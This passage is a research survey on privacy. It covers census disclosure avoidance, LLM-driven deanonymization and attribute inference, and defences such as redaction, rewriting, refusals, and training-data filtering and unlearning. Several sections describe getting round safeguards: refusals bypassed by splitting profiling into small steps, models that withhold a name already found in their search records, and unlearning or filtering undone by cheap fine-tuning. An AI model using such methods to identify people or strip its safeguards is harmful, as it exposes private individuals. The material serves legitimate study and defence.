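Redistricting caused the sharpest dispute, because states build voting districts of nearly equal population out of blocks. Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues argued in 2021 that the noisy data were not good enough for this, but they had tested trial data with more noise than the final version. Two Bureau statisticians, Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata, later judged the final file fit for drawing districts and for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. A congressional district contains so many blocks that the errors hardly affect its total, so the complaint is stronger for small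 towns that draw their own council wards.

Opponents have had less success in court. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy, and a federal court rejected the challenge, according to EPIC's *Federal Court Rejects Challenge to Census Privacy Protections* (2021). Columbia Gorge News reports that another suit was dismissed in 2026 and the plaintiffs refiled it without the claim about differential privacy.

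### The 2026 ban on noise

By then the government had changed its policy. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Under the order, coarsening (rounding, grouping or giving ranges) is the preferred method, and suppression (withholding values) is allowed only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise too, so the ban covers the main protection used in every census since 1990.

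Coarsening has a real advantage. A published range of 10 to 19 residents is true, and readers can see how vague it is, whereas a noisy count of 14 looks exact and may be wrong. But coarse totals are still open to subtraction. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other computer scientists co-signed, imagines a county where the towns of North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes only totals that combine two firms. With some invented numbers, the attack works like this:

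- The two breweries have 21 employees between them.
- The two publicly owned firms, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, have 32.
- The two South Bend firms have 29.

The first two totals add up to 53 and count North Bend's brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend firms' total of 29 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees. The arithmetic holds even though Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, is hardly neutral.

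An agency can prevent this by withholding more totals, but the losses can be large. In a simulation by the Bureau, only 10% of the data in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators could still be published without noise, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). For the redistricting data, Abowd's group tested the suppression rules from the 1980 census and found that they would remove up to 87.7% of the block-level tables. Mapmakers need block populations to draw districts. The 1980 rules still would not reliably prevent reconstruction, because they didn't withhold enough extra cells to stop people from calculating the missing ones by subtraction.

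The order leaves the confidentiality law in force, so the Bureau can't just publish exact tables and accept the risk. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, reported in August that the order had indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a large annual survey. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a Bureau employee says that if the policy stays, "it's the end of a lot of our data production". Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders say they are not discontinuing any products. The employee and the leaders could both be right if the products survive with much less detail.

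The Bureau had planned to use differential privacy for the 2030 census as well, but under the order it can't. It now intends to publish trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments before choosing a replacement.

It is also uncertain which answers the replacement will have to protect. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports that the administration has proposed dropping the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. That would remove race and ethnicity, the two answers that Abowd's group inferred. But Georgetown CCF's *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that the Bureau is including a citizenship question in its 2026 test, and many people would have more reason to fear exposure of that answer. The Center for Renewing America, which campaigned against differential privacy, complained that the method would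 make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship, but the confidentiality law requires the Bureau to keep that information private.

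## Language models that identify people from ordinary writing

Programs can match hospital files, film ratings and census tables mechanically because they come in rows and columns. People also reveal a great deal in ordinary writing, and language models can now extract this information, which until recently required a human reader.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test of attribute inference by language models. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and had nine models guess eight traits of the commenters, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was right 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses.

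In the researchers' illustration, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at one intersection, waiting for a hook turn, which is a right turn made from the left-hand lane. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are particularly common. The comment names no place, so software that deletes place names would not change it.

Accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, but the Reddit users never confirmed the correct answers. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording the traits they could infer, with the help of search engines and forum names that the models did not see. They tested the models on the 1,066 answers they were fairly sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight traits and 520 people. The 85.5% therefore measures the models' accuracy on traits that a careful reader could infer, not how often people's writing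 reveals a trait.

Because human answers were the standard, the test also couldn't show models outperforming people. But Staab's group estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as people and took 1/240 of the time.

### From traits to names

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent, meaning a model that can run its own web searches, could go from a person's traits to their name. They used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links, but kept details such as employers and interests. From these summaries, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. It gave no answer for nearly all the rest. The process cost $1 to $4 per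 person.

The researchers warn that these people are much easier to identify than most users of pseudonyms. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't hiding their identity and probably writes more freely about work than someone who is. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%.

In a second test, without web search, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a closed pool of about 89,000 from Hacker News. Their method shortlisted accounts that resembled each profile, then had a model compare the candidates and either choose one or abstain. For comparison, they also adapted the method that had matched Netflix ratings to IMDb profiles.

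| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Shortlist only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Shortlist, then comparison by a model | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The comparison step matters most when the searcher needs to avoid mistakes, presumably because a model can reject a close match over one contradictory detail. The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, since the old one was designed for ratings and here had to work with 332 yes-or-no attributes. But the old method also found almost nobody when the researchers tried it on Reddit users' opinions of films, which are much closer to the data it was designed for. The new method had trouble there too, and its success depended on how much people wrote. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users whose two sets of posts had one film in common, and 48.1% of those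 with ten or more.

Each of the 987 profiles had a match in the pool, and a real searcher couldn't count on that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the difference this makes:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Of those targets, the system matches a share T correctly and a share W to the wrong account. N is the share of targets without a match for whom the system names somebody anyway. Suppose T is 50% and W and N are both 1%. If every target has a match, precision is 98%. If only one target in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 33%, so two out of three identifications are wrong.

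A searcher can respond by accepting only the matches they are most confident in. From a test on Reddit histories split in two, the researchers estimate that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to support this estimate. The estimate requires the system to name someone wrongly for only about one in a million of the people without a match, and the test included 5,000 such people, too few to establish an error rate that low even if the system made no errors.

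### Interviews with the names removed

A more realistic test used interviews published in December 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the 1,250 interviews, professionals told an AI interviewer how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details, and unlike the Hacker News users, these people had not published their names alongside their words.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and 24 mentioned published work. Using models with web search, Li traced six of the 24 to specific publications, including dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The project descriptions acted as quasi-identifiers, like the birth date in Governor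 Weld's hospital record, and the interviewer's follow-up questions made them more distinctive.

Lermen's group tested their agent on 33 of the scientists and judged that it had correctly named nine. It also named two people whose careers didn't fit the transcripts. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports six confirmed cases from the same interviews. In all three studies, the researchers had to judge the matches themselves because nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the true names.

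The names matter because some of the scientists had criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, and some had described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules. Li asked Anthropic to take the dataset down. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

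Consent addresses part of the complaint. But the interviewer told the general workers in the study that their remarks "won't be personally attributed to you", which many people would take as a promise. The advice also assumes that people can tell which details would identify them.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. To find out how many people such a search misses, they generated 822 interviews with known subjects, using public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The best models identified 47% to 48% of these people. This is probably far above the rate for ordinary people, because everyone in the set had a public web page with details that a model could find.

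Two other results are more worrying. First, three of the models named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web. They used auxiliary information learned in training, which websites cannot remove from the models. Second, the models' confidence ratings were fairly reliable. For six of the set-ups with web search, keeping only the answers that the model rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Someone who knew none of the right names could therefore discard most of the wrong ones.

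### Starting from a name

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from known identities instead. They gave an agent the names and employers of 30 consenting academics and had it collect everything it could find about them online.

With its most accurate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found an average of 96 facts per person, and 93% were correct. Human experts found 15, all correct. The agent took about 21 minutes and cost less than $3 per profile, while the experts took about 18 minutes. Each of the agent's profiles contained about seven false statements, which could also do harm if an employer or a fraudster believed them.

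Academics leave unusually thorough public records, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who checked the results themselves. The agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city, from another city at weekends, and from expensive restaurants in both. The agent combined these posts to infer the volunteer's weekly travel routine, family home location and approximate wealth, none of which appeared in any single post.

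### What the writing leaves out

Models do much worse when the writing contains few clues. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) created more than 500 fictional social media users, each with twelve known traits, and made posts and pictures to fit them. They then scored six models on a scale of 0 to 100 for how well they recovered the traits. No model reached 6 on income, with or without pictures. From text alone, the average score was about 7 for age and 19 for sex. Adding pictures raised these to 44 and 93.

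Random guessing would score about 50 on sex, so the models probably gave no answer in many cases, perhaps because the posts didn't contain one. The 20 graduate students who tried the same task scored zero on income. This benchmark counted every trait of every fictional user, whether or not the posts hinted at it, whereas Staab's group tested only traits that a reader had been able to infer. The two sets of results are compatible because models infer traits well when the text contains clues, but much of what people write has no clue to a given trait.

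However, it is hard to predict which writing reveals personal facts. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers, much weaker than any chatbot, on Reddit comments. The classifiers predicted sex, age and country more accurately than always guessing the most common answer would. Forums about money revealed more than a forum devoted to a personality type, perhaps because people who discuss their finances also describe their lives.

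### Removing identifiers

The usual way to restrict what a model sees in text is to run software that blanks out names, places, dates and numbers. Such software removes stated facts but not implied ones. After Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft, GPT-4 could still infer location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, even though the tool had removed every place it recognised. Where human readers had found a trait easiest to infer, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%, but in the small group of hardest cases it fell only from 69% to 62%.

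Wen and Li got a similar result with web search. They masked named people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and halved the average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. But the false details would make the dataset of little use to anyone studying how people work.

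Removing the account name from a conversation has the same weakness. Some services pass a user's prompts to an AI company without identifying the user. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared such prompts with users' earlier conversations. They linked at least one conversation to its author for about 50% to 75% of the people in a set of coding sessions, and for up to 10% in a set of general chats. They allowed a false match for one in ten people outside the set, so a company with many new users would also get many wrong links.

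Removing identifying details also makes a model less useful to its user. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance generally fell when the input had no identifiers, and that stronger models lost the most. Performance fell most on tasks that depend on looking up specific facts. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised didn't help.

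### Rewriting

People could instead rewrite their own text before posting it, if they knew what to change. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Peddinti and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked which traits a model could infer. Participants spotted the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. People's difficulty in spotting what their text reveals is a problem for Anthropic's advice to its interviewees.

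The researchers then revealed the trait and asked for a rewrite that would hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber is a tool that detects personal information and replaces it. In texts where it detected any, it hid the trait 24% of the time with placeholders and 12% of the time with vaguer words.

Most participants paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because it usually kept the clue. Deleting the clue or making it vaguer worked more often. One text described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the Residenz to "a famous palace", and the model could still infer Munich. A participant succeeded by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man. Successful rewrites generally stayed close to the originals by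 an automatic measure of similarity, but a reader might disagree in this case, because the rewrite lost most of what made the story interesting.

Models can do this rewriting more systematically. One model predicts the trait and writes out its reasoning, and another edits the words that the prediction relied on. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested this approach on synthetic comments. It reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at inferring traits from 71% to about 27%, while Microsoft's masking tool reduced it to 56%. A separate rating by a model scored the rewritten text about 87 out of 100 for readability and preserved meaning.

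Rewriting protected some facts better than others. It cut one smaller model's accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but on income only from 51% to 41%. Accuracy on sex fell from 79% to 53%, about what guessing would achieve if the sexes were evenly represented. In that case, the rewritten text disclosed almost nothing about sex by Dalenius's test, though Yan and colleagues treat the result as a shortcoming.

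The same researchers also tried adding a string of characters that makes a model refuse to answer. This reduced accuracy to below 7% on several open models without changing the original words. But finding the string requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI don't fully provide, and a searcher who noticed the string could delete it.

### Refusals

An AI company can also train its models to decline such requests, which is an output-side control. In 2023, models rarely declined. Google's refused 10.7% of the requests from Staab's group, often apparently because a comment mentioned a subject like domestic violence. Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Meta's none.

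Chen and colleagues found that whether the model refused depended heavily on how they used it. The last column shows results for their own agent, which splits the work into many small steps.

| Model | No web search | Search and reasoning | Built-in research mode | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | not tested | 30% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

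Without web search, the models knew almost nothing correct about these academics, so many of the refusals protected little information. Gemini's research mode shows that a company can block this use completely. The same model then did the job in small steps, probably because summarising a page or checking whether two records agree looks like ordinary office work. Chen's group also added a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks. With that instruction, three of the four models tested refused none of the steps, and GPT-4o refused 7% of one kind of step.

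Standing instructions worked better when the model could see the whole task. In Wen and Li's tests, such instructions cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search, and in 58% it still described what set the person apart. A company that checked only the final answers would overestimate how well the instructions worked, because the name could still be in the agent's search records.

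Stricter refusals would also block legitimate requests. Volunteers in Chen's second study used their profiles to get pages about themselves taken down, and a model that refused every request to profile someone would have refused theirs. Refusals also don't bind anyone who downloads an open model, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody monitors what they do with it, as Lermen's *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* points out.

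### Cheaper, or more capable?

Lermen's group argue that models have mainly changed the cost of identifying people, because they use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise. This is largely right for a single target. Human readers set the standard in Staab's test, and a specialist in the right field might have recognised any of the publications Li found. Chen's experts found fewer facts than the agent, but they spent only 18 minutes on each person and might have found many more in a week.

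Because language models cost less than human investigators, they make it practical to identify people across a whole population. The closed test on Hacker News involved about 88 million possible pairs of profiles and accounts. A person checking one pair a second would need nearly three years of nonstop work, as well as knowledge of hook turns, dissertations in dozens of fields and any other subject that came up. A team could have covered all that, but nobody would have paid for one to identify 987 strangers.

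Most people used to be protected because identifying them took more effort than it was worth. In the Hacker News test, each attempt cost $1 to $4 and 67% succeeded, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. A human investigator who succeeded just as often but needed three hours per attempt, at $50 an hour, would spend about $225 per correct name. If someone's identity is worth $20 to a fraudster, a data broker or a hostile colleague, finding it would be too expensive at $225 but worthwhile at $6 or less.

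Low success rates also deter attackers less when each attempt costs so little. At Li's price, one pass through all 1,250 Anthropic interviews would cost at most $625. If that pass found the 43 people whom Wen and Li verified, the cost would be about $15 per person, although their actual search took several rounds and probably cost more. An attacker who wants any victim, rather than a particular one, can tolerate a 97% failure rate.

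When police tracking became cheap in the same way, the Supreme Court responded in *Carpenter* by requiring a warrant. No comparable rule stops a stranger from analyzing posts on a public forum. People who wrote under pseudonyms ten years ago can't go back and write more carefully, and any surviving copies of their posts can be analyzed later with better models.

Forums can restore some of the effort it once took to identify their users. Lermen recommends that they limit how fast anyone can download users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to search a whole site, but would also somewhat hinder researchers and archivists who need the same access. They would do little to protect someone whose stalker already knows which account to read, because any visitor can open a few pages of comments, which is enough to start from.

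## Training data with a fact or a subject removed

Some models identified Anthropic's interviewees without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Developers have more control over that knowledge than over the web, because they choose the training text. Data filtering means removing chosen documents or passages from that text. How well it protects a fact depends on how much of the removed material a model can infer from the rest, which differs greatly between removing one fact and removing a whole subject.

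### A city known only by its distances

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) studied the case where a single fact is removed from the training data. A developer might delete every sentence that states the fact and still leave evidence for it in hundreds of other documents. A model that puts this evidence together is using out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from facts scattered through its training data that don't appear in the prompt.

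The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that already knew ordinary geography, on new examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a well-known city and a place identified only by a code name. In one, "City 50337" was 16,900 km from Sydney. All the well-known cities were at least 2,000 km from the coded place, so the model couldn't get the answer from a close neighbour. The researchers also added random errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

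One distance only places City 50337, which was Paris, somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A distance from another city gives a second circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is correct. Because the distances contain random errors, a good estimate requires more than three, but the model had 5,045 examples for each of five hidden places.

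When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time, averaged over Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Guessing among the five cities would have been right about 20% of the time. The models could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between a local food and foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the local food an average probability of 57%. They were poor at estimating distances from the hidden places to nearby cities, though, probably because the new examples included no distance under 2,000 km.

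GPT-3.5 had learned about Paris in its original training and lacked only the link between the city and a code name. This makes the test easier than recovering a fact about a subject absent from the model's training data.

The other four tasks used coins and arithmetic:

| Task | What each training example contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | The result of one flip | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but 22 of 24 models leaned toward the right answer |
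| Functions | One input and output, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, such as "divide by 3 and round down" | Stated most of the simple rules |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Both rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task is the purest case of aggregation, since one flip reveals almost nothing. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models' probabilities still reflected the difference.

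But the effect was unreliable. The models struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition, and their answers could change with the wording of the question. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to recover hazardous knowledge this way, because doing so would require much more complex inferences. That judgement concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both attempted.

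The models seem to have made these inferences during training rather than when they answered. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city, coin and parity tasks when the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt and did not let it write out any reasoning. A developer who monitored the model's written reasoning would therefore not see it work out that City 50337 was Paris.

### Traits that no document states

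In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can explain what it sees using facts from its training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training text described these habits but included no examples of them. They then showed the model sample replies in one chatbot's style and asked the model for its own name.

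GPT-4o clearly succeeded only with Pangolin. It gave the name Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of vowels than before. It was better at describing a chatbot's behavior than at naming the chatbot, so it could often identify the pattern without connecting it to the name it had learned.

In other experiments, models have drawn broad conclusions from narrow training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to choose risky options and later called themselves risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds and began to behave in general as if it lived in that century. A filter for outdated opinions would not have removed the list of bird names.

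All these experiments used a small, concentrated set of examples that supported the same conclusion. In ordinary web text, clues to a deleted fact would be rarer and mixed with much unrelated material, which could make them harder to combine. But the variety of ordinary text might also help a model infer the fact, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge. These results therefore don't show how often a model recovers deleted facts in practice.

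### Removing a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed a subject instead of a fact from the training data. The subject was biology related to biological weapons, and they measured the models' knowledge of it with harmless questions on neighbouring topics. They wanted to protect open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and change. A company can't take such a model back after releasing it.

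A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then searched every training document for those terms and kept the more than 90% that contained fewer than two. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main training set. A milder version filtered the main set the same way, but for the final stage of training it passed documents with two or more terms to a classifier, a small model that judged them by their content. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

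The team trained several models from scratch, some with the filters and some without. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Ignorance was hard to test for because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, which has four options per question. Like the guesses about race in the census experiment, such a score can look like knowledge when it isn't. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores also fell on the remaining multiple-choice questions, though less than with the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. The filters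 caused no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps, but the models still did poorly on it. Other developers' safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but the cost to an attacker remains small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these retraining runs costs about $50 in computing time and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable texts and knows how to fine-tune a model. Getting the texts and the skill may be harder than paying for the computing time.

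O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the questions.

### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but it doesn't stop users from supplying information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, which served as auxiliary information.

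The researchers designed these questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can still read about the removed subject, but not that it could combine many papers or notice an expert's mistake. The researchers also point out that someone with a search tool could read the papers directly, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable for single facts but weaker for tasks that require understanding and connecting a large literature.

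A technique called circuit breaking did stop the models from using the summaries. It adjusts a trained model so that text on the forbidden subject disrupts its internal processing. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and summaries in the prompt.

Companies that keep their models on their own servers could use this weakness to their advantage by training a model without the hazardous material and letting it consult a database of that material only when a trusted user asks. Much of the protection would then come from controlling access to the database.

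### The cost of imperfect labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Deep Ignorance filter has 44% precision and 98% recall. The filter therefore misses few hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it removes are harmless.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 hazardous documents. At those rates, the filter removes 9,800 of them and about 12,500 harmless ones, leaving 200 hazardous documents in place. Some of those harmless documents would have taught the model biology that students and doctors need. Making the filter more lenient to raise precision would usually leave more hazardous text behind.

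Missed documents may be a bigger problem in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted documents, which found that the number needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same is true of hazardous text, a filter with a fixed recall protects less as training sets grow, because it misses more documents. In a training set ten times as large, it would miss 2,000 hazardous documents instead of 200.

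Filtering by whole documents is also imprecise. An article on growing vegetables in water may mention in passing that the method reduces the risk of food poisoning. A filter for medical content must either delete the whole article or let the remark through. A model can learn something about a filtered subject from many such remarks. Researchers found in 2019 that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

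### Filtering single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the model could read the medical words in a document but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those words.

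The researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect of filtering by how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. It would need about 30 times less than the largest model trained with whole documents removed, and more than 7,000 times less than the largest model trained with medical words replaced by placeholders.

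The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked about health, one replied that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores on other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably change, but filtering tokens slightly reduced performance on biology. When both methods reduced medical performance by the same amount, filtering tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents did.

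Models trained with token filtering could still learn to refuse medical questions, although a model that knows nothing about medicine might be bad at recognising them. After training to refuse health questions, the models with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The models trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The filtered models' internal activity distinguished medicine from other subjects but separated neurology from infectious disease poorly, so a developer would find it difficult to permit one branch of a removed subject and forbid another.

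Label errors are also a problem for token filtering. The classifier disagreed with the researchers' reference labels for 11% of tokens, and the reference labels also contained mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing any token that looked even slightly medical. This removed more useful text, but larger models learned enough from the rest to make up for some of the loss.

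### A part of the model that can be cut out

Another approach keeps the hazardous text in the training data and controls where the model stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of a model's parameters for one subject and deleted that part after training. They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove.

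The training treats articles in three ways:

- Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved parameters.
- For some of the articles labelled as other subjects, the model runs with the reserved part switched off, so it learns to manage without it.
- The remaining articles train the whole model normally.

This method improves on filtering in the third group. Some of those articles contain biology that the labels missed, and a filter would have left it for the model to learn. Here the reserved part already specialises in biology, so most of what the model learns from a missed article should end up there too and be removed when that part is deleted.

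The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, where they knew the right labels. They treated Spanish as the subject to remove and left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. The leak got smaller as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

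On Wikipedia data, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did when both kept the same amount of other knowledge. It made training about 5% or 6% less efficient. Reversing the removal took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a strict filter. The researchers expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. The method also produces two models from one training run, one with the subject and one without, so a developer could reserve the full version for trusted users.

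These models are tiny by current standards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using a related method to remove unwanted behaviour from models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but in later stages of training. It is still unknown whether a large model learning a subject from scratch would keep all of it in a small part of itself.

### Why removal after training is less durable

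Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. It takes much less compute than training a new model. It can look more thorough than filtering at first, but it was easier to reverse in two studies. In Rathi and Radford's tests, a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, was initially much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it recovered fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the unlearning took one-thirteenth as much retraining text as undoing the token filter with placeholders. Shilov and colleagues reversed RMU on their Wikipedia model in 50 steps, compared with 325 to 350 for filtering.

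The usual explanation is that later training hides knowledge without erasing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes safety training as often only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. An attacker only has to undo that training to recover the abilities, but would have to teach the subject to a model trained on filtered data.

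O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, without trying to teach the hazardous subject. The models protected only by circuit breaking quickly recovered their scores on that subject, while the filtered models did not improve. Both groups were trained on the same text, so it probably didn't contain the answers, and the knowledge must still have been in the circuit-broken models.

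*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression during training. The researchers removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that used some of the removed text to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical research each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The models in the unlearning row were also trained on filtered text.

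| Protection | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 180,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 170,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 1,580,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, retraining took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, while the benefit of unlearning hardly changed. Suppression somewhat reduced performance in biology, but much less than in medicine.

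An attacker could still undo the suppression in the largest model with roughly 2 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the about 20 billion it learned from. This probably overstates how quickly the model learned medicine, because some of its improvement on this measure could come from picking up the style of research papers. On medical questions, the suppressed models remained worse than the filtered ones even after longer retraining, though by then they were no worse than the models with token filtering.

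### Viruses withheld from a biological model

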